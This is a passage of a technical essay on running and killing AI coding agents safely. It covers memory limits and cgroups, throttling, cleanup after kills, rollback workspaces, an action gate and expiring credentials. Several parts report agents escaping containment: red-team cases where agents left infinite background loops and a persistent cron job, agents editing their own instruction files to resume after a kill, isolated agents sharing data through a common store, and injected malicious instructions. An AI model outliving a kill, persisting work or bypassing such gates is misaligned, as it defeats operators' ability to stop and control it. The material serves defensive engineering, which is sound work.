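A 10% kill rate therefore means 1.11 attempts per finished run, 50% means two, and 90% means ten.

Memory determines how many agents can run at once, so the rate of finished runs is proportional to `(1 - p) / limit`. Halving the limit doubles the number of agents, and the machine finishes more runs as long as the lower limit kills fewer than half of them:

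| Memory limit per agent | Agents in 128 GB | Kill rate at which the gain over a 4 GB limit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 32 | – |
| 2 GB | 64 | 50% |
| 1 GB | 128 | 75% |
| 264 MB | About 500 | 94% |

These break-even points assume that the 4 GB limit kills nothing and that a killed attempt takes as long as a complete one. On average, memory peaked about 65% of the way through the measured runs, so a killed attempt would usually be somewhat shorter. The table also counts only finished runs. At a 50% kill rate, the operator could pay for nearly twice as many tokens per result, which would eliminate the gain with an expensive model.

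The formula's bigger weakness is that it assumes attempts are independent. A test suite that needs 4 GB will need it on every attempt. If one task in ten always exceeds the limit and the others never do, 10% of first attempts are killed and the formula predicts 1.11 attempts per task. But nine of the tasks finish on the first attempt, and the tenth never finishes, however often the supervisor restarts it.

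Kills caused by a memory shortage across the whole machine behave differently. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) ran batches of agents in Firecracker microVMs without enough memory for all of them, and allowed each failed run up to five retries. With no memory management, as few as 20% of attempts succeeded, but every run finished within its six attempts. If each attempt had failed independently with a probability of 80%, about 26% of runs would have failed all six times (0.8⁶). Later attempts probably had better odds because the pressure eased as other runs completed.

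A supervisor should check the receipt from a killed command before retrying it. If the command hit its own memory limit, a retry will probably fail again unless the command gets more memory or takes a different approach. If the whole machine ran short of memory, waiting and retrying is reasonable.

The supervisor also repeats less work if it kills only the command that exceeds its limit, rather than the whole run. Suppose a run consists of 50 commands and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. If the supervisor kills the whole run whenever a command does so, each attempt has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of finishing, and a run needs 1.65 attempts on average. If it kills and repeats only the affected command, it runs an average of 50.5 commands instead of 50.

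### Guaranteed memory and the kill threshold

So far, one number has served as both the memory the machine reserves for an agent and the limit at which the kernel kills it. These can be set to different values, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows what happens when they are the same.

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processor capacity and memory, which Anthropic's set-up treated as both a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit. A container that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly, was killed. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, and the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's sandbox provider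 let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommendation (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Configuration | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise of the baseline (p = 0.40) |
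| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Raising the limit from 1x to 3x prevented many kills but did little to improve the score. Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it hit the limit. Counting every killed run as a lost success would therefore overstate how much the limit lowers the score.

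The pattern changed above 3x. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain most of the gain. With more resources, agents could use approaches that hadn't been possible before, such as installing large libraries or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing the usual Python data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with the standard library and stayed within the limit.

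The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another set of software tasks, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The right amount of extra memory therefore depends on the task, and the factor of 3 comes from one benchmark.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold separately, with enough room between them that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. In cgroups, `memory.min` can protect the guaranteed allocation, and `memory.max` sets the kill threshold.

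Setting the memory guarantee separately from the kill threshold also eases the 32-agent limit. If an operator keeps the 4 GB kill threshold but guarantees each agent only 1 GB, the machine can run 128 agents. Their thresholds add up to 512 GB, four times the machine's memory, but at an average of 264 MB each, the agents would use only about 34 GB. Zheng and colleagues report that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time, so at most two or three agents would usually peak together, and the machine has room for about 26 at peak.

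This again assumes that agents' memory peaks are independent, but agents that start the same job together tend to peak together. Zhang and colleagues tested this by submitting many copies of the same run at once, and failures rose sharply when nothing controlled memory use. An operator who overcommits memory in this way needs a plan for simultaneous peaks, even if they are expected to be rare.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

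The Terminal-Bench team took this approach for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with a large amount of spare processor capacity, memory and time, then chose settings that were still generous enough not to affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. According to Snorkel AI, which contributed to the benchmark, agents in earlier testing had failed some tasks they could do because the budget was too small. In the 50 version 4.0 tasks that Li and colleagues recorded, the allowances ranged from 2 to 16 processors and from 4 to 16 GB of memory.

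Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit. Frontier models rarely or never reach it, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the permitted length. Tight time limits had lowered scores on the earlier version 2.1. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching harnesses with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy on that version by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the slower harness had been running out of time.

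An eight-hour limit suits a whole benchmark task, where an unnecessary kill produces a misleading score. It is too long for a single command, because a deadlocked test suite could use up all of the task's time. Deadlines can be nested like memory limits, with a ten-minute limit for each command inside the eight-hour limit for the task.

A team can calibrate limits for its own repositories in the same way:

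1. Run typical agent tasks with several times the expected memory and time.
2. Record the peak memory and duration of each command. The kernel keeps the peak in the cgroup's `memory.peak` file.
3. Lower the limits in steps until kills start to change the results, and settle above that point.
4. Repeat the exercise when the model, the harness or the test suite changes.

If healthy runs of a test suite peak at about 700 MB, a kill threshold of 2 GB is nearly three times the peak. The same threshold would kill pydicom's test suite on every run, so a single default won't work for all repositories.

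### Slowing a command down instead

Zheng and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their measurements. They argue that if memory bursts are short and unpredictable and a restart uses a lot of resources, a controller should slow or freeze a command that uses too much memory instead of killing it. A two-second burst may end before the controller has to kill anything. Their system, also called AgentCgroup, applies this approach in three ways.

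It gives every shell command a separate cgroup. A wrapper intercepts each call to `bash -c`, creates a group inside the agent's own, runs the command there, records its peak memory and duration, and then removes the group. The harness needs no changes. A limit can then apply to a test run without restricting the 185 MB of memory that the harness needs.

The control logic runs inside the kernel as eBPF programs, which Linux checks for safety and then runs at set points in its own code. When a command exceeds its memory limit, an eBPF program can return a delay, and the kernel pauses the command for that long. If the memory shortage persists, the system freezes the command's cgroup. A supervisor outside the kernel takes tens of milliseconds to detect memory pressure and respond, while an eBPF program takes microseconds.

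Before running a command, the agent can also set a variable such as `AGENT_RESOURCE_HINT="memory:high"`, which the wrapper translates into a value for `memory.high`, the soft limit. If the command still runs out of memory or stalls for too long, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to do less at once. The agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

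Whether an agent could give accurate hints is an open question, but the TenonAgent experiments suggest how hard the task is. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to predict each command's memory use from the command, the prompt and the agent's earlier steps. It flagged 83% of the commands that went on to use more than 1,024 MB, and 77% of its warnings were correct. These predictions are useful for deciding which commands to start together, but a supervisor that used them to set kill thresholds would put about one heavy command in six under a limit meant for light ones.

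### The trace-replay test

Zheng and colleagues tested the kernel part of AgentCgroup by replaying memory traces from two of their recorded runs at 50 times the original speed. One run had high priority and peaked at 421 MB. Two copies of the other run had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each. The three replays together needed about 1,233 MB but had 1,100 MB available.

The kernel killed one of the low-priority processes without AgentCgroup, but all three processes finished with it, after the kernel had delayed the low-priority ones 239 times. The high-priority process took 2.8% longer with AgentCgroup. In a milder test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile memory allocation latency from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

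The reported survival rates of 66% and 100% therefore differ by a single process. The shortage was also mild, about 11% of the combined peak, and it was certain to pass because every trace came from a healthy run that eventually released its memory. None of the processes was a runaway. The test also didn't involve a model, so it couldn't evaluate the hints or the feedback messages. Zheng and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and plan to test live agents.

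The memory control also requires a modified kernel. In 2026 the seventh version of the necessary patches, *mm*, was still a request for comments. According to *Controlling memory-management with BPF*, none of the many proposals for managing memory through BPF had reached the main Linux kernel by that year's summit of kernel memory developers.

### What others found when they tried it

Two groups have since compared their own systems with versions of AgentCgroup, and in both cases it did badly.

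Zhang and colleagues ran batches of agents on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup prevented out-of-memory crashes, but a batch of SWE-bench tasks took 120.6 minutes and a batch of scientific tasks took 293.4 minutes. With TenonAgent, the batches took 21.3 and 7.9 minutes. The scientific batch took only 43.4 minutes with no controls, despite crashes and retries.

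They attribute the delay to the soft limit, set to 400 MB for tasks classed as light. A command that legitimately needed more, for example to load a dataset, kept hitting the limit. Each time, the kernel stopped the command and took back memory it needed again a moment later, so the machine spent its time moving data to and from the disk. A much higher limit avoided this but no longer prevented memory shortages, and they found no setting that worked across their tasks.

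Li and colleagues studied how throttling can mislead agents that act on how long their commands take. For example, an agent trying to speed up an algorithm will draw the wrong conclusion if another agent's test run slowed its program. With AgentCgroup, 52–84% of commands, depending on the workload, took less than 10% longer than in an uncontended run. That share was close to what they got by filling the machine with no further control.

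Contention of this kind can change results drastically. Li and colleagues rescored identical final programs from AlgoTune, a benchmark that rewards faster code. On an overcommitted machine, scores differed from the reference by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. Throttling distorts timings in much the same way, though this test did not involve AgentCgroup.

Neither comparison tests the full design fairly, and both come from developers of competing systems. Zhang and colleagues classed whole tasks as heavy or light in advance, whereas AgentCgroup takes hints for individual commands. Li and colleagues couldn't create a cgroup for each command in their set-up, so their version throttled the entire sandbox. They also simulated the agent's response to feedback by relaxing the limit after 30 seconds of throttling. Still, the stalls result from how `memory.high` works, and better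 hints would make them rarer but not eliminate them.

Both groups prefer to act before a command starts. TideSand holds back the model's reply until the machine has enough free capacity for the command in it. To the agent, this looks like a slow model, and the command then runs at full speed. For a few demanding commands, TideSand also saves the sandbox's state beforehand. If the machine becomes overloaded, TideSand stops one of these commands, restores the saved state and reruns the command later. It saved state for fewer than 3% of commands and had to stop and undo fewer than 0.5%. The machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as it did with full reservation.

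### A throttled runaway still needs a deadline

Throttling works when high demand is temporary. A fork bomb or a memory leak won't stop on its own, so slowing it down only postpones the decision about whether to kill it. Suppose the test suite has a soft limit of 1.5 GB and a hard limit of 2 GB, and throttling slows a leak to 1 MB per second. The leak would then take more than eight minutes to fill the last 500 MB, which is most of the suite's ten-minute deadline. During that time, the suite keeps at least 1.5 GB from other agents, because throttling can't recover memory that a program has filled and still holds.

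Some throttled processes never reach the hard limit. Kubernetes developers planned to set the soft limit, `memory.high`, automatically for containers in version 1.28. In their tests, a container that rapidly allocated memory reached the soft limit and stayed stuck there indefinitely. It used memory as fast as the kernel could reclaim it, so it neither finished nor grew enough for the OOM killer to end it. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021), the developers cancelled the feature's release and later traced the problem to kernels older than Linux 5.9. The version planned for Kubernetes 1.37 leaves the soft limit off unless an operator turns it on.

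Newer kernels guarantee that a throttled process makes some progress, but that progress may be too slow to be useful. Zhang and colleagues saw multi-hour stalls on Linux 7.0.

Freezing is more predictable because it stops all growth, but a command cannot finish while frozen. If a controller freezes several agents near their peak memory use, none of them can finish and release memory, so the machine can stay full. TenonAgent reduces this risk by letting one growing sandbox continue even when memory is very short, provided its predicted growth still fits.

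A supervisor that throttles or freezes commands therefore still needs a deadline, and must decide how much of a command's waiting time counts toward it. If all frozen time counts, the supervisor could kill a healthy test suite for a delay that the controller caused, but if none does, a command could stay frozen forever. A sensible compromise is to allow the suite its ten minutes of running time and cap frozen time separately, perhaps at another ten minutes.

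### Does a kill lose the conversation?

The case for throttling an agent rests largely on what terminating it would lose. Zheng and colleagues list "Lose all LLM context" as a consequence of terminating a coding agent, meaning the conversation the model has built up over many steps. They add that this context can't be saved or moved, and that a restarted agent may take a completely different path.

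In their experiments, Claude Code ran inside the same container as its commands. In that layout, if the container dies, the conversation in the harness's memory is lost. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the company's early hosted agents had the same weakness, but the session log now sits outside the container, so Anthropic can reconstruct a whole run from it at any point.

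TenonAgent provides a stronger test because it destroys sandboxes on purpose. Its controller keeps the conversation outside the sandbox. When memory is short, the controller picks agents that are waiting for the model, saves their files, checks that nothing else in their sandboxes needs to be kept, and then removes the sandboxes. When an agent's next command arrives, the controller builds a new sandbox and restores the files.

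In live runs, Zhang and colleagues found that 93.4% of the pauses between commands met these conditions on SWE-bench, and all of them did on the scientific tasks. TenonAgent removed a sandbox about 397 times per SWE-bench batch, taking roughly two seconds each time, and about 124 times per scientific batch, taking roughly four. The agents solved about as many tasks as they did without TenonAgent. If killing a sandbox destroyed the agent's context, this many kills should have affected the results.

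These removals happened between commands, when no work was in progress, and only when the agent didn't depend on a running server, an open shell session or data in a live Python interpreter. A kill during a test run still loses that run, and it can interrupt a program while it is writing a file. The claim about lost context is therefore true only when the agent's conversation is held in the processes that the kernel kills.

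Putting the harness and the command in separate cgroups, as in the earlier configuration, provides this protection on a laptop without a hosted service, because an OOM kill at the command's limit leaves the conversation intact. Agents like Quine's, whose conversation exists only in the process being limited, would first have to save it elsewhere.

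## What remains after the processes are dead?

When a process tree is killed, the kernel stops the processes, frees their memory and closes their files, but it doesn't undo anything they have already done. If the supervisor kills a test suite at its ten-minute deadline, the files the tests wrote, the containers they started through Docker and the emails they sent all remain.

| What remains | Why killing the tree misses it | What deals with it |
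|---|---|---|
| Half-written files and lock files | Files don't depend on the process that wrote them | Repairing them, or discarding the workspace |
| Scheduled jobs | A scheduler outside the tree holds them and starts them later | Deleting the job |
| Processes that another service started on request | They belong to that service's cgroup | Asking the service to stop them |
| Cloud machines | They run under another kernel | The provider, on request or when a lease runs out |
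| Messages and payments | They have already reached someone else | A correction or a refund, at best |

SIGKILL can stop a program halfway through writing a file. To avoid leaving a partial file, some programs write to a temporary file and rename it once it is complete, so a kill leaves either the old version or the new one. The kernel releases the locks it manages when their holder dies, but some programs mark a lock by creating a file, which stays. For example, if Git is killed while it holds `index.lock`, later Git commands that need the lock fail until someone deletes the file.

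Other leftovers come from commands that use a background service to start processes. `docker run -d postgres` sends Docker's service a request to start a database and then exits. The database's processes descend from the service and run in a cgroup outside the tool call's, so neither using `cgroup.kill` nor ending the command's PID namespace kills them. The simplest protection is to keep the socket that programs use to contact such a service out of the sandbox.

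*Cordon* (2026) applies database-style transactions to agents. It separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from actions that outsiders can see, which the system has to delay, audit or compensate for. Compensating means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. No second action offsets a sent email, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorization for actions that can't be offset. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that if a command uploads a private file, restoring the local copy does not undo the disclosure.

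Few agent systems offer rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Loops and jobs that come back

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software from the email-deletion case, and each had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of permanent storage. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights.

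OpenClaw can wake an agent without a message from a person. Every 30 minutes, it sends the agent a "heartbeat" prompt with instructions to follow the checklist in `HEARTBEAT.md`. This is different from the heartbeats that watchdogs monitor. Cron jobs, named after the Unix scheduler, wake the agent at set times.

In one case study, someone other than the owner tried four times to draw two agents, Ash and Flux, into an endless loop:

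1. Ash had to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped properly.
2. Ash had to write the time of its last check into `HEARTBEAT.md` and watch that file for staleness. It started two background shell scripts, both infinite loops, and reported that the setup was complete. Asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash warned that the scripts would be hard to kill later. It left the existing two running and offered to build a more scalable version.
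3. Ash had to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. Each agent had to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Token use was small, at under 7,000 a day. More seriously, two ordinary-sounding requests left behind work with no end condition. How often this happens is unknown, because the case study consists of single attempts with two agents, both running on the model Kimi K2.5. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely scheduled work without explicit instructions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run because of software bugs.

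A kill would have affected the two kinds of leftover differently. If the harness had started Ash's command in its own cgroup, the background scripts would have stayed in that group, and one write to `cgroup.kill` would have ended both. Flux's cron job is harder to stop. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's long-running main process, and saves its jobs to disk. Assuming Flux used this scheduler, the job would work as follows:

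1. The agent registers the job, and the Gateway saves it.
2. The agent's command exits. Its process tree is now empty, so there is nothing left to kill.
3. At the scheduled time, the Gateway wakes the agent, which may start a new process tree.
4. If a supervisor kills the new tree, the saved job remains, and the Gateway wakes the agent again at the next scheduled time.

Killing the Gateway only interrupts the schedule, because the Gateway reloads its jobs when it restarts. An operator also has to delete the job. Scheduled tasks on Cloudflare's agent platform also survive restarts, and they can do anything a user's message could trigger (Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*). Newer versions of OpenClaw can set a time limit for each run of a job, but this doesn't limit the number of runs, whereas giving every job an expiry date would.

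Work can also resume from an ordinary file. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, so if an agent adds a line to `HEARTBEAT.md` and is then killed, the line takes effect again at the next heartbeat. Work can also outlast the process that began it through shared storage. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated shared information through a common store in July 2026. After a kill, an operator should check every scheduler, instruction file and shared store that the agent could write to.

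### A workspace that disappears with its processes

Local files are easier to handle because the harness can decide in advance where a command's changes go. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes the branch context, which ties a group of processes to a copy-on-write workspace. At the end, the harness either commits the changes to the original directory or aborts and discards them.

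Wang and Zheng designed this for agents that try several solutions at once, such as three different bug fixes in separate branches. The original directory is read-only while the branches exist. The first branch to commit changes the original files, which invalidates the other branches because they started from the old versions. A single branch works equally well for a command that the supervisor may have to kill.

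The file part, BranchFS, already exists. It is a FUSE file system, meaning that an ordinary program handles the file operations and the kernel forwards requests to it. It works in four steps:

- When a command first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's own directory and makes the change there.
- When a command deletes a file, BranchFS writes a marker that hides the original.
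- On a commit, BranchFS applies the deletions, copies the changed files to the parent and invalidates the competing branches.
- On an abort, it deletes the branch's directory.

Suppose the test suite deletes a configuration file and is halfway through writing a results database when the deadline passes. An abort restores the configuration file and removes the half-written database and any lock files in the workspace.

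Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a directory with 100 files and 310 for one with 10,000, so the size of the directory made almost no difference. The time to commit or abort depended on how much the branch had changed:

| Data changed | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.317 ms | 0.315 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.514 ms | 0.365 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

Each figure is the median of ten trials on a small machine with 8 GB of memory. At this rate, committing 500 MB of newly installed packages would take about a second, much less than the installation itself. Performance is worse for large files, because changing one byte of a 1 GB database copies the whole file. Dong and colleagues criticize ordinary overlay file systems for the same behaviour.

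Reading is also slower. In its default mode, BranchFS read a 50 MB file at 19% of the normal speed. A faster mode reached 82%, but it requires administrator privilege, which BranchFS does not otherwise need. The evaluation measured only speed, so it does not show how well BranchFS protects the original files if a crash interrupts a commit.

### What `branch()` would add

BranchFS manages files, while other software manages the processes. Wang and Zheng therefore propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, which would create the file branch and its process together. When one branch commits, the kernel would kill the competing branches. When a branch aborts, the kernel would discard its files and end its processes.

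In February 2026 this call was only a design. By 19 May, when Wang and Zheng presented it at the Open Source Summit (2026), they had a prototype:

| Part | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| BranchFS and a Python library for using it | Released |
| Creating, committing and aborting through `branch()` | Prototype of three patches to Linux 6.17, tested in a virtual machine |
| A barrier that stops branches from signalling each other | The option exists but has no effect yet |
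| Branching a process's memory | Not built |
| Inclusion in the main Linux kernel | Not yet submitted |

In the prototype, the create operation took 61 to 70 microseconds and the commit took 12 to 25. Wang and Zheng describe these measurements as sanity checks rather than final benchmarks.

One argument for a new system call is that a process could fork before the supervisor moves it into its cgroup, but `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` already removes that risk. A stronger argument is that a supervisor that fails partway through the other setup steps can leave behind a mounted file system or a stray process. Memory branching also needs the kernel, but it matters little after a kill because there is no process left to return to.

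A harness can get most of the benefit with existing tools:

1. It creates a BranchFS branch and starts the command in a new cgroup and PID namespace, with that branch as its workspace.
2. If the command succeeds and its cgroup is empty, the harness commits the branch.
3. If the command passes a limit or its deadline, the supervisor writes to `cgroup.kill`, waits for `populated` to reach 0 and aborts the branch.

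Waiting for `populated` matters most before a commit, because a process that is still running could be halfway through writing a file.

The harness also has to decide who may commit. In the `branch()` design, the process inside the branch commits its own work, which is convenient for a trusted test script but risky when the agent is faulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar staged workspace in which the user can commit or discard the changes but the agent can't. For untrusted commands, the supervisor or the user should decide whether to commit.

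An abort undoes only changes made through the branch. BranchFS covers one directory, so a command that can write elsewhere can still change the system's list of cron jobs. A symbolic link with an absolute path can also lead out of the branch to the original file. Wang and Zheng state that an abort does not roll back network traffic or other outside effects. They leave it to future work to hold back those effects until the branch is committed.

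### Refusing actions from a stopped run

SoundGate, the gate that Khan built for *Stop Means Stop*, addresses outside effects by checking each action before it happens. A small wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate, which runs as a separate process, and performs the action only if the gate releases it. Each submission names the run it belongs to, carries a key that identifies the action and indicates whether a person must approve it. The gate checks the submission in a fixed order:

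1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The first check matters most for a kill switch. A worker thread can outlive a cancelled run, but the gate rejects its late submission. The same applies to any process that survives a kill, so a supervisor should cancel the run at the gate before writing to `cgroup.kill`.

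Khan repeated the tests of six agent frameworks with the gate in place, and the gate blocked the late actions in all six. In the live test of approval pauses, it cut the number of runs with an early action from 215 to none. In another 400 runs, Khan planted malicious instructions in the agents' input. Actions went ahead early in 121 runs without the gate and in none with it.

A correct gate should produce zero when every tool obeys it, so these results mainly show that the code follows its rules. Reaching zero required fixing a bug, found through randomized testing, that let the gate release the same action twice. Khan also killed the gate during a run and restarted it. Because the gate had logged its decisions to disk, it still refused actions from the cancelled run. If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses every action.

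The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate write actions, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The tasks typically took more than half a minute.

All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. A developer who forgets to wrap one tool leaves a path around the gate. Khan offers two ways to have the kernel close that path for network traffic. One puts the tool in a network namespace, a private network where it can reach only the gate. The other attaches small eBPF programs to the tool's cgroup so that the kernel refuses connections to any address but the gate's. A forgotten wrapper then causes a visible error instead of an unapproved action.

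These network rules don't cover shared files, local sockets or shared memory, so Khan adds a system-call filter for them. In a test of three such channels, an unwrapped tool got through all three without the filter and none with it.

An agent with a fixed set of tools, such as one that issues refunds and sends emails, can realistically meet the condition. This is much harder for a coding agent with an open shell, because `git push`, `pip install` and `curl` can contact outside services without using a wrapped tool. If the kernel blocks every destination except the gate, those commands stop working. A tool under the same restriction can't send its own approved request either, so a separate process with network access has to send it.

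SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released. If the supervisor kills a run while an approved payment is waiting for the bank's reply, the payment may still go through. Some actions take effect in stages. If a person approves reserving money on a card but rejects the final charge, the reservation remains until something cancels it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat actions already visible outside the system, unless the system recorded which ones went out. SoundGate recognizes duplicates only within a single run, so if a supervisor cancels a run and starts the task again as a new one, the gate would allow the same payment a second time. Before restarting a task, the supervisor should check the gate's log for actions that the killed run completed.

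### Letting access run out

A simpler remedy is to give the process tree only credentials that expire soon. A credential is the password, key or token that a program presents to an outside service. A kill removes the copy in a process's memory but doesn't cancel the credential itself, so a copy in a file, on another machine or with another agent still works:

```
remaining access = time the credential expires - time of the kill
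```

Suppose the test suite receives a cloud credential when it starts, and the supervisor kills the suite at minute ten. Any surviving copy of the credential gives access for another 7 hours and 50 minutes if the credential lasts eight hours, but for only one more minute if it lasts eleven minutes.

For longer tasks, a supervisor outside the process tree can keep issuing short-lived credentials and stop when it kills the tree. If the supervisor crashes, the renewals stop too. Unlike SoundGate, this needs no wrapper around each tool, because the outside service enforces the expiry.

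A credential's expiry limits how long a leftover process can act, but one minute is enough to send hundreds of emails. Some services check a credential only when a connection opens, so an existing connection may continue past the expiry. The credential also must not allow its holder to renew it or create new ones. Where the service supports revocation, the supervisor should revoke the credential at the time of the kill and treat expiry as a fallback.

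An expired credential doesn't switch off a machine that the agent has already rented. Suppose an agent rents a cloud machine for $4 an hour on a Friday evening, and the supervisor kills the agent soon afterwards. If nobody notices for 60 hours, the machine costs $240. If the machine instead had a 30-minute lease that only the supervisor could renew, it would run for at most 30 minutes after the last renewal, costing about $2. DeepSeek's sandbox system uses a time-to-live for the same purpose.

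The cloud provider or a separate program that the agent can't change should enforce the lease. A shutdown timer inside the rented machine is weaker, because an agent with administrator rights could disable it, and the provider may keep charging for the disk after the machine shuts down. The supervisor should also create the machines for the agent and label each one with its run, so that it can find and delete them all when it kills the run. Any machines it misses will end when the lease expires.
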